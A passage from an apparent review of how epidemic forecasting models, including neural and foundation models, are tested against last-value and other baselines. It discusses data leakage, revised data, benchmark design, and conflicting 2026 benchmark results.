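| Deaths, Germany | 2 | 510 | 246 | 415 | 216 |
| Cases, Poland | 1 | 18,119 | 11,917 | 14,100 | 8,862 |
| Cases, Poland | 2 | 35,107 | 34,212 | 37,980 | 24,620 |
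| Deaths, Poland | 1 | 275 | 286 | 339 | 148 |
| Deaths, Poland | 2 | 529 | 702 | 856 | 289 |

For German deaths one week ahead, the ensemble had a skill of 49% over the last value and about zero over extrapolated growth. Deaths in Germany rose steadily during the study, so extrapolating the growth did as well as the ensemble. Of the ten submitted models with a score for this target, five beat the last value but only three beat extrapolated growth. For Polish deaths two weeks ahead, the last value was the harder baseline to beat. The ensemble's skill was 45% over the last value and 59% over extrapolated growth.

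Exponential smoothing was never the best of the three baselines, although its 95% intervals were the most reliable, containing 71 of 76 outcomes. Bracher and colleagues attribute its mediocre scores to the width of those intervals. They also included it in the ensemble in most weeks because it performed about as well as the submitted models. The ensemble therefore outperformed a baseline that was usually one of its own components.

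Adding baselines after a study has begun is risky because a team that has seen the results could choose ones that favour its model. Bracher and colleagues disclosed the additions and reported all three sets of scores, so readers can see that the extra baselines made the German death forecasts look less impressive.

The share of models that beat the same baseline can vary from year to year. In CDC's flu forecasting challenge, 6 of 23 models beat the last-value baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021-22 and 2022-23 seasons*.

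### When cases are rare

For a disease with few cases and no clear trend, repeating the last observed value can be one of the weaker baselines. Keyel and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models*, compared ten baselines, which they call null models, for severe West Nile virus infections. They predicted each US county's yearly count from 2004 to 2021 using only data from earlier years. The comparison covered 159 counties where the virus had appeared in at least 11 years and 1,880 where it had appeared in one to ten.

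| Null model | Prediction for a county | Years with the best score, frequent counties | Years with the best score, infrequent counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | A count distribution fitted to the county's past mean and spread | 8 | 9 |
| Historical | Random draws from the county's past counts | 5 | 0 |
| Always absent | Zero cases | 2 | 8 |
| Incidence | A distribution based on the county's past rate per person | 2 | 1 |
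| Autoregressive | A first-order autoregression with normally distributed errors | 1 | 0 |
| County mean | The average of past counts | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled mean | The average over all counties | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled incidence | A distribution based on the national rate per person | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | Any count from zero to the county's past maximum, all equally likely | 0 | 0 |
| Prior year | Last year's count | 0 | 0 |

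The county mean, which R² uses as its baseline, had a worse CRPS than five of the other null models in the frequent counties and six in the infrequent ones. The prior-year rule, the yearly version of the last-value baseline, was not the best in any year. That is unsurprising if the correlation between a county's counts in successive years is below 0.5. Keyel and Kilpatrick expect rules based on the recent past to do much better on data with a strong trend, so this ranking of null models shouldn't be applied to weekly flu admissions.

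The ranking also depends partly on the score. Suppose a county has no cases in four years out of five and ten cases in the fifth. Predicting the mean of 2 every year gives an average CRPS of 3.2, predicting zero gives 2.0, and predicting the full distribution of past counts gives 1.6. But the RMSE is 4.0 for the mean and 4.5 for zero, so squared error reverses the order of those two forecasts. A zero forecast can never warn of an outbreak, but a model with a worse CRPS than that forecast has added little for that county.

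Keyel and Kilpatrick trained six of the null models on records of 5 to 17 years, and only the uniform model's rank changed. It got worse with more data, probably because a single large outbreak raises its upper limit in every later year. They recommend testing a disease model against several null models.

### Is the last value too weak or too strong?

Some critics consider the last value too weak a baseline because it ignores obvious trends. If admissions have risen by a fifth every week for a month, extending that trend would give a better forecast. A network may therefore beat the last value just because it continues trends, as the German death forecasts suggest. The last value also ignores the season, so a network forecasting flu could beat it just by learning that cases rise in December and fall in March.

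But a rule that follows the trend overshoots at turning points. Bracher and colleagues found that their two extra baselines did not systematically beat the last value. Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, used mean percentage error to compare four-week-ahead forecasts of US cases with a static baseline and a linear trend. About two-thirds of the models failed to beat the static baseline and a third failed to beat the linear trend, so replacing the last value with a trend would have made the test easier. The criticism is therefore a good reason to add a second baseline while keeping the first.

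The last value can also be an unfairly strong baseline. It always predicts a plateau, and German COVID-19 cases were on a plateau for roughly half of the ten-week study, so Bracher and colleagues were not surprised that it did well. At short lead times, it can leave so little room for improvement that one season of weekly forecasts is too short to reliably detect even a perfect model's advantage. Failing to beat the last value under those conditions doesn't show that a model is bad.

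If a model doesn't beat the last-value baseline at a given lead time, its extra cost and complexity aren't yet justified at that lead. A longer test that covers rises, peaks and declines reduces the influence of any single plateau, where the last value happens to forecast well. A model may still be more useful than its average error suggests, because repeating the last value can never predict a surge. To show this, a paper would need to report separate scores for the weeks around turning points.

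A related dispute concerns Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated flu activity from web searches. Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that a "recency heuristic", which repeats the latest observation, forecast flu better than Google Flu Trends did. They argued that researchers should test complex models against such rules. In a December 2020 commentary, *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor agree that such comparisons should be routine but consider the evidence narrow because it came from a single series and from forecasts without a measure of uncertainty.

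Ben Taieb and Taylor also argue that the result may not carry over to newer neural networks. A simple rule often beats a flexible model on a short, noisy series because the rule has little or nothing to estimate, while the model overfits. A network trained on many regions together can be more complex with less risk of overfitting. This is plausible, but the regional ILI test can't confirm it without a last-value baseline.

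One alternative is to score each model relative to all the others instead of against a fixed baseline. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) did this in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, noting that the right baseline for an epidemic isn't obvious and that the choice affects relative performance. This method ranks the models fairly well, but it can't show whether even the best one is worth using, because the best of several poor models would still rank first.

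For weekly flu forecasts one to four weeks ahead, a network should have to beat at least the last observed value, a seasonal baseline and one fitted model, such as exponential smoothing or an ARIMA with a seasonal term. Beating the last value shows that it can predict some of the change from the current level. Beating the seasonal baseline shows that it has learned something about the current season, and beating the fitted model shows that it improves on a much simpler method. For COVID-19, whose waves are less regular, extrapolating recent growth is probably a more useful second baseline than the seasonal average.

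Testers should choose these baselines before they see the results and report scores separately for each lead time. If they want to compare a network with only the strongest baseline, they should choose it using earlier seasons. Choosing it from the test results would give the baseline hindsight that the network doesn't have.

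## How can a test make a neural model look better than it is?

Even against a strong baseline, a neural model can look better than it is if information from the test data leaked into its training, or if the test covers only a few easy weeks. A 2021 study of COVID-19 in India had such a leak, and its test periods also differed greatly in difficulty. A US flu benchmark that researchers still use has a long record but very few separate test periods.

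### Shuffled data in India

Chandra, Jain and Chauhan (2021), in *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India*, trained three kinds of LSTM to forecast daily cases one to four days ahead. The bidirectional version reads the input window forwards and backwards. In the chronological test, the networks trained on data from April 15, 2020 to May 15, 2021 and forecast cases from May 16 to September 27, 2021. In the shuffled test, the researchers randomly split the same data into training and test sets of the same sizes. Each RMSE below is averaged over 30 training runs and all four lead times.

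| Inputs | Network | India, shuffled | India, chronological | Delhi, shuffled | Delhi, chronological | Maharashtra, shuffled | Maharashtra, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cases | LSTM | 19,734 | 35,540 | 1,568 | 266 | 4,762 | 1,925 |
| Own cases | Bidirectional | 21,058 | 37,948 | 1,628 | 242 | 4,653 | 1,748 |
| Own cases | Encoder-decoder | 10,732 | 62,595 | 825 | 435 | 2,365 | 1,594 |
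| Several states | LSTM | 19,524 | 13,325 | 1,413 | 1,693 | 3,981 | 1,983 |
| Several states | Bidirectional | 18,677 | 9,271 | 1,449 | 2,021 | 3,888 | 1,886 |
| Several states | Encoder-decoder | 22,274 | 15,250 | 1,621 | 801 | 4,925 | 2,211 |

For India, the encoder-decoder LSTM with the country's own cases as input had an RMSE nearly six times as high in the chronological test as in the shuffled one. Shuffling lets the network learn from future data because neighbouring examples overlap. If one example uses days 101 to 106 to predict days 107 to 110, and the next uses days 102 to 107 to predict days 108 to 111, they share nine of their ten days. When the first is in the test set and the second is in the training set, the network has already been trained on almost the same input and on the correct values for days 108 to 110. About three-quarters of the examples went into training, so more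 than nine in ten test examples would have had an immediate neighbour in the training set.

If windows of length L start s steps apart, neighbours share (L − s)/L of their data. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) calculates overlap this way and recommends reporting it with every result from a random split. In its tests on sensor data, increasing the spacing from 2 to 100 steps lowered the precision measured with random splits by a median of 0.256, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that drop may come from having fewer training windows. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for machine-learning-based science, also warns that randomly splitting a time series is likely to make results too optimistic.

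But the shuffled test gave the higher RMSE in 13 of the 18 comparisons in the table, including all three for Delhi with its own cases as input. The two tests cover different days, and RMSE is measured in cases, so it tends to be low when cases are few. Delhi's case total rose by about 487,000 in the worst month of the second wave but by only 921 in the last month the study lists. The chronological test covered mostly quiet months like that one, while the shuffled test drew days from the whole record, including the peaks. Delhi's low chronological RMSE is therefore weak evidence of skill, and it doesn't show that shuffling was harmless.

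India's chronological test began nine days after the national peak of about 390,000 cases a day, so it included some very high counts. But on those same days, the encoder-decoder's RMSE fell from 62,595 with national cases alone to 15,250, about a quarter as much, when it used cases from all the states. The difficult period therefore explains only part of the gap between the shuffled and chronological results.

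To separate the effect of leakage from the difficulty of the test days, a tester has to score the same days with and without the leak. Albelali and Ahmed (2025) came close to this in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, using an LSTM for daily temperature. They used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the record into ten parts and tests the network on each part in turn. Dividing the record at random gave an RMSE of 1.67, and dividing it into consecutive blocks gave 1.85, so random division lowered the measured error by about 10%.

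In a separate experiment, Albelali and Ahmed kept the parts consecutive but built the windows before dividing the record, so some windows crossed the boundaries. This lowered the RMSE by up to 20.5% in cross-validation, with the largest effect at the longest lag. With a single chronological split, the effect was usually below 5%. Few windows cross a boundary, so other differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the 20.5%.

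### Falling error and a missing baseline

In the chronological test on India's national series, Chandra and colleagues found that the networks using national cases alone had smaller errors at longer lead times. They don't explain why, but a network that underestimates high counts could produce this pattern while cases are falling. Suppose cases fall by 5% a day from 300,000, and the network predicts 240,000 for each of the next four days. The actual counts are 285,000, 270,750, 257,213 and 244,352, so the error shrinks from 45,000 to about 4,400. The forecast looks more accurate at longer lead times only because the counts have fallen towards it.

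Chandra and colleagues also divided the counts by the maximum of the whole series, including the test period. This can leak the height of a future peak. If that peak is four times as high as anything in the training data, the scaled training values stop at 0.25, so the model is trained on a scale that a forecaster couldn't have known. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists such scaling as an indirect form of leakage. The scaling probably did no harm in the national chronological test, because the peak fell within the training period.

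The researchers forecast a three-day average of cases, which is easier than forecasting single days. If each average covers the current day and the two before it, tomorrow's figure shares two of its three days with today's. The table also averages error over four lead times, which hides how error changed with lead time.

A bigger problem is that the study left out a last-value baseline. Suppose national cases fell by 4% a day from 350,000 at the start of the test. Repeating the last value would be off by 14,000 one day ahead and about 53,000 four days ahead, and by much less later in the summer. The encoder-decoder's average RMSE of 62,595 is higher than all of these errors, so the baseline would probably have beaten it. The bidirectional LSTM that used data from all the states had an RMSE of 9,271 and may have beaten the baseline, but the study doesn't compare them.

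### A flu benchmark with three or four winters

Papers on general time-series forecasting often use a national series of weekly US ILI, with 966 weeks of data beginning in 2002. Models usually take 36 weeks of input and forecast the next 24, 36, 48 or 60 weeks, and the error is pooled over all leads. Jafari and colleagues note that PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeLLM all used it.

*Beyond Extrapolation* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 617 training windows, 74 validation windows and 170 test windows. The test windows come from the last fifth of the record, about 193 weeks, which contains only three or four winters. Those weeks can hold eight 24-week periods or three 60-week periods without overlap. At the 60-week horizon, the 134 test windows overlap so much that a single winter peak can fall within 60 of them. A model that happens to forecast one unusual winter well can therefore gain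 a large advantage.

The task is also far from what public health needs. Jafari and colleagues point out that CDC's targets run from the current week to three weeks ahead, and that a single national series hides the regional differences that matter for local decisions. A forecast 60 weeks ahead extends into the next flu season, and the latest weeks of data contain little information about that season.

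Zeng, Chen and colleagues tested very simple models on this benchmark in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022). They ran the last-value baseline, the linear models and Pyraformer themselves, and took the other transformer results from an earlier paper. The RMSEs below are square roots of the published mean squared errors.

| Model | Next 24 weeks | Next 36 weeks | Next 48 weeks | Next 60 weeks |
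|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 2.57 | 2.67 | 2.56 | 2.43 |
| NLinear | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| DLinear | 1.49 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| FEDformer (transformer) | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.69 |
| Autoformer (transformer) | 1.87 | 1.76 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| Informer (transformer) | 2.40 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.29 |
| Pyraformer (transformer) | – | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.77 |

The entry is blank because the paper's value is a misprint. The paper gives Pyraformer a mean squared error of 1.420 and a mean absolute error of 2.012 at 24 weeks, but a mean squared error can't be lower than the square of the mean absolute error.

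NLinear had the lowest error at every horizon, 19% to 28% below that of the best transformer. It subtracts the last value from the input window, forecasts each future week as a weighted sum of the result, and adds the last value back. In effect, it learns a correction to the last-value baseline. Zeng and colleagues attribute its advantage on ILI to a clear shift between the training and test values. A model that starts from the latest level can adjust to the shift more easily.

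Part of the linear models' advantage may come from their longer input windows. By default, Zeng and colleagues gave the linear models 336 time steps of input and the transformers 96, because the transformers tended to overfit longer windows. On weekly flu data, a window has to be longer than a year to include the same season one year earlier, so a 36-week window leaves it out.

Most of the transformers beat a baseline that repeats the last observed value, but this baseline is weak over such long horizons because it carries a winter peak forward into summer. Its error was lowest at the 60-week horizon, which includes weeks when the same season has returned. Zeng and colleagues did not include a seasonal baseline, so their results don't show whether even NLinear beats an average of earlier winters.

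### Calls to replace the old benchmarks

Later papers criticize the benchmarks as well as the models. *Fidel-TS* (2025) calls a group of older datasets, including ILI, small and outdated, and warns that newer models may already have trained on them. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) objects to using the same fixed horizons for unrelated data. Its replacement benchmark has 50 little-used datasets and 98 tasks, with each horizon chosen according to how people would use the forecast.

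Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, want to keep benchmarks but change how researchers report the results. They question whether a drop of 0.003 in mean squared error is meaningful and suggest examining errors window by window. They also acknowledge that standard tests make papers easier to compare, which Zeng and colleagues relied on when they compared their linear models with published transformer results. But for epidemic forecasting, the case for replacing the ILI benchmark is stronger, because it covers too few winters and better reporting can't fix that.

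*In-Context Inpainting for Time Series Forecasting* (August 2026) still forecasts ILI 24 to 60 weeks ahead and compares its model with the transformers Informer, Pyraformer and LogTrans. In the 2022 results, Informer and LogTrans had at least 60% higher RMSE than NLinear, a weighted sum of past values, at every horizon. Pyraformer did even worse at the three horizons with a valid figure. A new model could therefore beat all three transformers and still be less accurate than NLinear.

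### Untuned baselines and lucky runs

A researcher who tries many settings for a new model but runs its competitors with default settings gives the new model an advantage unrelated to its design. On the national ILI benchmark, Jafari and colleagues found that papers report inconsistent errors for the same models even when they claim similar settings, so readers can't easily tell a better design from better tuning. An author can also make a new model look better by copying the worst of these published errors for the competing models.

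A test can also favor a neural model when the baseline uses a different forecasting method. Zeng and colleagues note that early papers compared direct transformers only with iterated baselines, whose errors compound over long horizons. They suspected that much of the reported improvement came from this difference rather than from attention.

Reporting only the best of many training runs lowers the reported error through luck. If errors are normally distributed across runs, the lowest of 30 will on average be about two standard deviations below the mean. In India's chronological test, the encoder-decoder's RMSE had a mean of 62,595 and a standard deviation of 8,932 across runs, so the best run might have scored about 44,000. Chandra and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting means.

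Choosing favourable test data also makes a model look better than it is. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Roque and colleagues in which 46% of models could appear to be the best if a tester picked four suitable datasets. That evidence comes from general forecasting. Epidemic researchers could select runs or datasets in the same way, but this is not a documented practice.

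### Using revised data

Revised data have distorted at least one prominent epidemic comparison. Suppose hospitals have reported 800 admissions when a forecast is made, later revise that figure to 1,000, and report 1,050 for the next week. Repeating the last value gives an error of 250 in real time but only 50 in a later test that uses the revised figure. A new model given the revised figure therefore has an unfair advantage over forecasts that other teams made in real time.

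In 2026, Aygün and colleagues reported in *Nature* that ERA, an AI system that writes forecasting programs, had beaten the CDC's ensemble at forecasting COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25. ERA's mean WIS was 25.9, 11% better than the ensemble's 29.1. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) grouped the same forecasts by how much the latest value available at the forecast origin was later revised.

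| Later revision of the latest value | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS ÷ ensemble's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA had no advantage where revisions hardly changed the latest value and a 31% advantage where they changed it most. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference in WIS. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains nearly all of the improvement.

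The evidence for leakage is strong, but the size of its effect is less certain. ERA was still 8% better where revisions were only 1% to 5%, and heavily revised weeks may also be harder to forecast for other reasons. Rerunning ERA with only the data available at each forecast origin would show how large the effect is. Bracher and Funk note that a substantially changed version later did well in real time, so the leak doesn't show that the method is poor.

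### Pretraining on the test data

A foundation model can look better than it is if its training data includes the test data. *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024) lists the training data for one such model, Moirai. The list includes CDC's ILI data, daily COVID-19 deaths and 1,258 weekly series from Project Tycho, an archive of historical disease records. A test of Moirai on those ILI records would therefore partly measure memorization.

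*Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) tested Moirai on 17 diseases from Project Tycho and called the test "zero-shot", meaning that the model had no training on the target data. But Moirai's training data also included series from Project Tycho, though some of them may differ from those in the test. This overlap would favour Moirai over the paper's own model.

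The problem can spread when developers reuse one another's data collections. According to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), the training data for Timer-S1, a newer model, includes data from the collection used for Moirai. Meyer and colleagues traced the use of 401 datasets across 22 foundation models and found that only 6% had not been used to train any of them.

A model can also learn about the test period from other series. Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the S&P 500, and tested it on the S&P 500 during the 2020 crash. The mean absolute error up to May 1 was about 190 when the training data for the seven indices extended through the crash, compared with 217 when it stopped in December 2019.

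The same could happen with flu. A model trained on one region's data through an unusually early winter could use what it learned to forecast that winter in a neighbouring region. This is plausible because flu seasons in nearby places often coincide, but the size of the effect in epidemic forecasts is unknown, and Meyer and colleagues say it is largely unknown for real foundation models in general.

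A gap in time between pretraining and testing prevents both kinds of overlap. *PEMS* (2023) pretrained its epidemic model on Project Tycho data only up to 1980. When comparing several foundation models, Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data from after the latest date in any model's training set.

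## Why did two benchmarks of 2026 reach opposite verdicts on the last-value baseline?

Two benchmarks from May 2026 seem to disagree about whether epidemic models beat the last-value baseline. EpiCastBench compared 15 models on 40 datasets. Its baseline had the highest median error at every horizon, and two foundation models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, had the lowest. SpatialEpiBench (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) compared 13 models with the last-value baseline on 11 datasets, and every model beat it less than half the time.

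The two benchmarks probably disagree less than they seem to. EpiCastBench's published errors suggest that its baseline didn't repeat the last value. EpiCastBench's ordinary networks also had a mixed record against that baseline, and Lyu and colleagues tested no foundation models.

### How each benchmark tested its models

A fixed-origin test makes all its forecasts for a series from one date, while a rolling-origin test makes them from several. EpiCastBench describes its test as both "fixed-origin" and "rolling-window". The test more likely uses one origin per dataset and horizon, because the error formulas in the paper's appendix cover a single block of consecutive forecasts that starts right after the training data, and the appendix gives no number of origins.

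| | EpiCastBench | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 40 datasets, 21 of them on COVID-19 | 11 datasets, nine daily and two weekly, mostly from the COVID-19 period |
| Models besides the baseline | Two foundation models and 12 others, including an LSTM, a transformer, DLinear and tree-based models | 11 spatial networks, DLinear and a simple ARIMA |
| Origins | Probably one per dataset and horizon | Many, with regular retraining |
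| Lead times | Every step of a short, medium or long horizon | From one day to four weeks |
| Length of record | From under 100 to over 500 observations | 100 observations for each round of training |
| Main scores | MASE, RMSE, MAE and a percentage error | Share of forecasts that beat the baseline, and RMSE |
| Uncertainty | Tests on the models' ranks | 95% intervals from resampling months |

EpiCastBench's main score, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides a forecast's MAE by the average absolute change from one observation to the next in the training data. A MASE of 2 means that the forecast's average error was twice that change. The benchmark averages each score over all the series in a dataset, then ranks the models on each dataset. It uses the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, and a follow-up test to compare each model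 with the best one. The Friedman test rejected equal performance at every horizon (p < 0.01). Ranked by MASE, the two foundation models were not statistically distinguishable.

Most of the networks that Lyu and colleagues tested are spatial, meaning they forecast a region partly from its neighbours' data. Each network takes the latest 12 observations as input and trains on 100 observations. The researchers retrained the models every eight time steps but chose settings such as network size only once, by a grid search on the first training window. Their confidence intervals reflect differences between months, not between training runs, so a lucky or unlucky run could affect a model's result without widening its interval. For both the networks and the baseline, they used final, revised data instead of the incomplete counts a forecaster would have had.

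### Where the networks lost to the last value

On weekly ILI data up to 2019, the results depended on lead time. One week ahead, every model did worse than the last-value baseline, but four weeks ahead, some did slightly better. This fits the earlier calculations, in which even a perfect model has little room to beat the baseline one week ahead. On daily doctor visits for COVID-like illness, no model clearly beat the baseline at any lead time.

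When Lyu and colleagues scored only outbreak periods, almost no model beat the last-value baseline, even though repeating the last value can't predict a rise. All but two models were significantly worse, with errors up to 12% higher. During a month-long COVID-19 outbreak in Missouri around New Year, for example, several models predicted only small increases and others detected the outbreak only near its end.

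All the models forecast far too few cases during outbreaks and slightly too many at other times. Some of this bias is unavoidable, because an algorithm labelled the outbreaks using the complete series. Suppose a region has 100 cases, and there is a one-in-five chance that the number doubles and otherwise it stays the same. The best mean forecast is 120, which is 80 too low if the outbreak happens and 20 too high if it doesn't. But the last-value forecast would be 100 too low in the outbreak, so a perfect model would still beat it during outbreaks. The bias alone therefore doesn't show that a model is bad, but losing to the last value during outbreaks is much stronger evidence that it is.

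Lyu and colleagues then tried five additions, which they call epidemic priors, that other researchers use to adapt general networks to epidemics. Two of them, adding calendar information and removing zeros and outliers from the training data, lowered RMSE by more than 20% for some combinations of model and dataset. The other three build in knowledge of transmission, for example through the equations of a disease model, and often gave gains of 5% to 15% when they helped. But the additions made models worse more often than they improved them.

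Choosing the best combination of additions for each model and dataset lowered RMSE by 9% on average. Some models then beat the last-value baseline, though many still didn't. These results are optimistic because they assume a forecaster would know in advance which combination works. Choosing combinations specifically for outbreaks didn't change the conclusion about outbreaks.

Removing zeros and outliers from the scoring helped the networks more consistently than removing them from the training data. Many models' RMSE relative to the baseline improved by 10% to 25%. On US COVID-19 cases, the best version of each model then beat the last value at nearly every lead, although this did not happen on every dataset. Zeros and outliers make up about 23% of the US series. Some are probably reporting faults, such as a day with no report followed by a double count, and a forecaster may not care about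 predicting those. But the filter can also remove a real surge, and nobody knows when making a forecast which future values it will exclude.

Lyu and colleagues gave an AI system called TusoAI 24 hours and $20 to improve a simple network, using ILI data to judge its progress. The resulting model beat the last-value baseline on 6 of the 11 datasets. The researchers had told TusoAI to use the map of neighbouring regions, but a version of the model without any spatial information kept much of the improvement. The weak results of the spatial networks may therefore be due more to their particular designs than to neural forecasting in general.

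The spatial networks still did worse than the last-value baseline when the regions were smaller. For US cases seven days ahead, the baseline had an RMSE of 0.792 across states, and the best spatial network had 0.859. Across 295 hospital referral regions, the baseline had 0.808 and the best spatial network 0.845. DLinear, which uses no data from neighbouring regions, matched the baseline at this finer scale.

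### Was the EpiCastBench baseline really the last value?

EpiCastBench's main text describes its naive baseline as repeating the last observation, and its appendix defines it as a random walk, which gives the same forecast. But the baseline's published errors on several COVID-19 datasets don't fit that description. The table compares the baseline's MAE with that of two other models for India and the Czech Republic.

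| Dataset | Horizon | Naive baseline | Random forest | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Short | 636,000 | 6,146 | 516 |
| India | Medium | 642,000 | 6,450 | 1,312 |
| India | Long | 657,000 | 13,300 | 2,279 |
| Czech Republic | Short | 217.2 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Czech Republic | Medium | 218.1 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Czech Republic | Long | 220.4 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The Indian series must be running totals, not daily cases. The LSTM's percentage error on them was almost 200%, the maximum, so it must have forecast close to zero. Its MAE of 1.1 million is therefore about the average size of the counts, which is well above India's national peak of about 390,000 cases a day. A running total changes little from one day to the next, so repeating the last one should give a good forecast, but the naive baseline was off by more than half the total.

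The random forest's error sets an upper limit on the error of a true last-value forecast. A random forest averages values it saw in training, so if it was trained on the totals themselves, it can't forecast a total higher than the last one. Since actual totals almost never fall, a last-value forecast would have been at least as accurate as the forest. Its MAE over the short horizon would have been at most 6,146, less than 1% of the published figure. Adding random steps to the last value wouldn't explain the difference, because over a short horizon they would move the forecast by only a few typical daily changes.

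The historical mean would explain the errors much better. In the Czech data, Chronos-2 missed by less than one case on average, so the counts at the end of the series were easy to predict from recent ones. The baseline missed by about 217 at every horizon. An average that includes the large waves of earlier years would be too high by a nearly constant amount once cases had almost vanished. The average, and therefore its error, would also rise slightly at longer horizons, as the published errors do, because a longer test block leaves fewer of the quiet final days in the training data.

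This explanation is an inference from the published errors, and only the benchmark's code could confirm it. It may not apply to every dataset, but 21 of the 40 cover COVID-19, and similar errors appear for Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland. EpiCastBench therefore doesn't provide good evidence that the last value is a weak baseline. If the benchmark used the historical mean instead, the baseline's high error at short leads is unsurprising.

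### The ordinary networks did not do so well

Even against this baseline, most of the recurrent and attention-based networks that EpiCastBench trained from scratch had mixed results. The table shows the number of datasets on which each model had a lower error than the naive baseline over the short horizon. The counts use MASE, or MAE where the published MASE is missing or unreadable.

| Model | COVID-19 (21 datasets) | Other diseases (19 datasets) | All 40 |
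|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (foundation model) | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| DLinear (linear) | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Transformer (attention-based) | 9 | 8 | 17 |

The LSTM beat the baseline on only 6 of the 19 datasets for other diseases, and the transformer lost on most datasets of both kinds. Over the short horizon, the naive baseline's average rank on MASE was 10.3 out of 15, close to the transformer's 10.2 and better than the 11.8 of N-BEATS, another neural network. The headline result, that the baseline had the highest median error, summarizes the same scores by their median instead of by average rank.

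DLinear is the only fitted model in both benchmarks. It beat EpiCastBench's baseline on just over half the datasets, and it beat the last value less than half the time in the test by Lyu and colleagues. That difference is small enough to have a simple explanation, especially if EpiCastBench's baseline was weaker.

The foundation models' success is a separate finding that doesn't depend on the baseline. Chronos-2 and TimesFM had average ranks of 2.0 and 2.4 over the short horizon, while the next-best model, a neural network called KAN, had 5.7. Both were less accurate than the naive baseline on only two datasets, COVID-19 in Chile and dengue in Brazil. Overlap between their pretraining data and these public series could account for some of the lead. Lyu and colleagues didn't test foundation models, so their results don't establish whether such a model would beat the true last value.

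### Origins, leads and weekdays

With a single forecast origin, the result depends heavily on the date chosen. In the earlier hospital example, the last value's errors are two to three times as large when forecasts start from the peak week as when they start from the first week. A tester who used only the peak week would conclude that the baseline was poor. EpiCastBench reduces this risk by using 40 datasets, but they aren't independent. Many of the COVID-19 series cover overlapping periods, and one covers the EU while others cover EU countries such as Belgium, Germany and Italy. The Friedman test treats the datasets as independent, so its p-values are probably too small.

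Rolling origins would change the size of EpiCastBench's errors and perhaps the ranking of its models. But the lack of rolling origins can't explain the baseline's result for India, because the last running total would be a good short-term forecast from almost any date.

Longer horizons don't explain the disagreement either. EpiCastBench's baseline already had the highest median error over the short horizon, and its average rank on MASE stayed between 10.0 and 10.6 at all three horizons. Horizon length matters more in the other benchmark, where the ILI models caught up with the last-value baseline between week 1 and week 4. Foundation models may well have a larger advantage at longer horizons, as EpiCastBench reports, but that affects only the size of their lead.

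Weekly reporting patterns could hurt the last-value baseline in one benchmark and help it in the other. Suppose laboratories again report 120 cases on each working day and 60 on each weekend day. Repeating Friday's figure for the next seven days gives an MAE of 17, and repeating Sunday's gives 43. A forecast for exactly seven days ahead has zero error, whichever day's figure it repeats. EpiCastBench scores whole blocks of consecutive days, so this pattern would increase the error of a true last-value forecast on daily data. Lyu and colleagues use leads that include 7, 14 and 28 days, at which the last value always comes from the same day of the week as the target, so the baseline automatically matches a pattern that a network has to learn.

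The size of this effect is uncertain. Lyu and colleagues suggest that weekday effects made the results on doctor visits noisy, and calendar information helped some models considerably. But on US cases, a rule that repeats the value from the same weekday had a higher RMSE than the last value (1.12 compared with 1.03). If weekday reporting dominated that series, the rule should have done better than the last value at leads that aren't whole weeks.

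Smoothing may give the last value another advantage. Four of the 11 datasets are already smoothed, three of them with seven-day averages. If ρ is the correlation between successive values, the best one-step forecast that uses only the latest value has an RMSE √((1+ρ)/2) times that of the last-value baseline. For pure daily noise around a constant level, ρ is 0 and the forecast's RMSE is 29% lower than the baseline's. After seven-day averaging, neighbouring values share six of their seven days, so ρ is 6/7 and the RMSE is only 4% lower. This advantage disappears at leads of seven days or more, when the averages no longer overlap, so it can't explain the baseline's success at those leads.

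### One hundred observations

A training window of 100 observations is short for a neural network. It covers less than two years of weekly data, or about 14 weeks of daily data, which may include only one wave. With 12 days of input and a lead of 28 days, the daily window provides at most 61 training examples per region. A network can learn from all the regions together, but their waves often coincide. By contrast, the regional ILI test by Jafari and colleagues used about 20 years of data.

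Lyu and colleagues checked this explanation by doubling the training history to 200 observations on five datasets. On each dataset, the same method was most accurate at both history lengths, and the table gives its RMSE.

| Dataset | Most accurate method | 100 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 cases | DLinear | 0.914 | 0.818 |
| US ILI | STGCN (spatial network) | 0.824 | 0.811 |
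| US COVID-19 admissions | ARIMA | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Italian COVID-19 cases | Last value | 0.646 | 0.646 |
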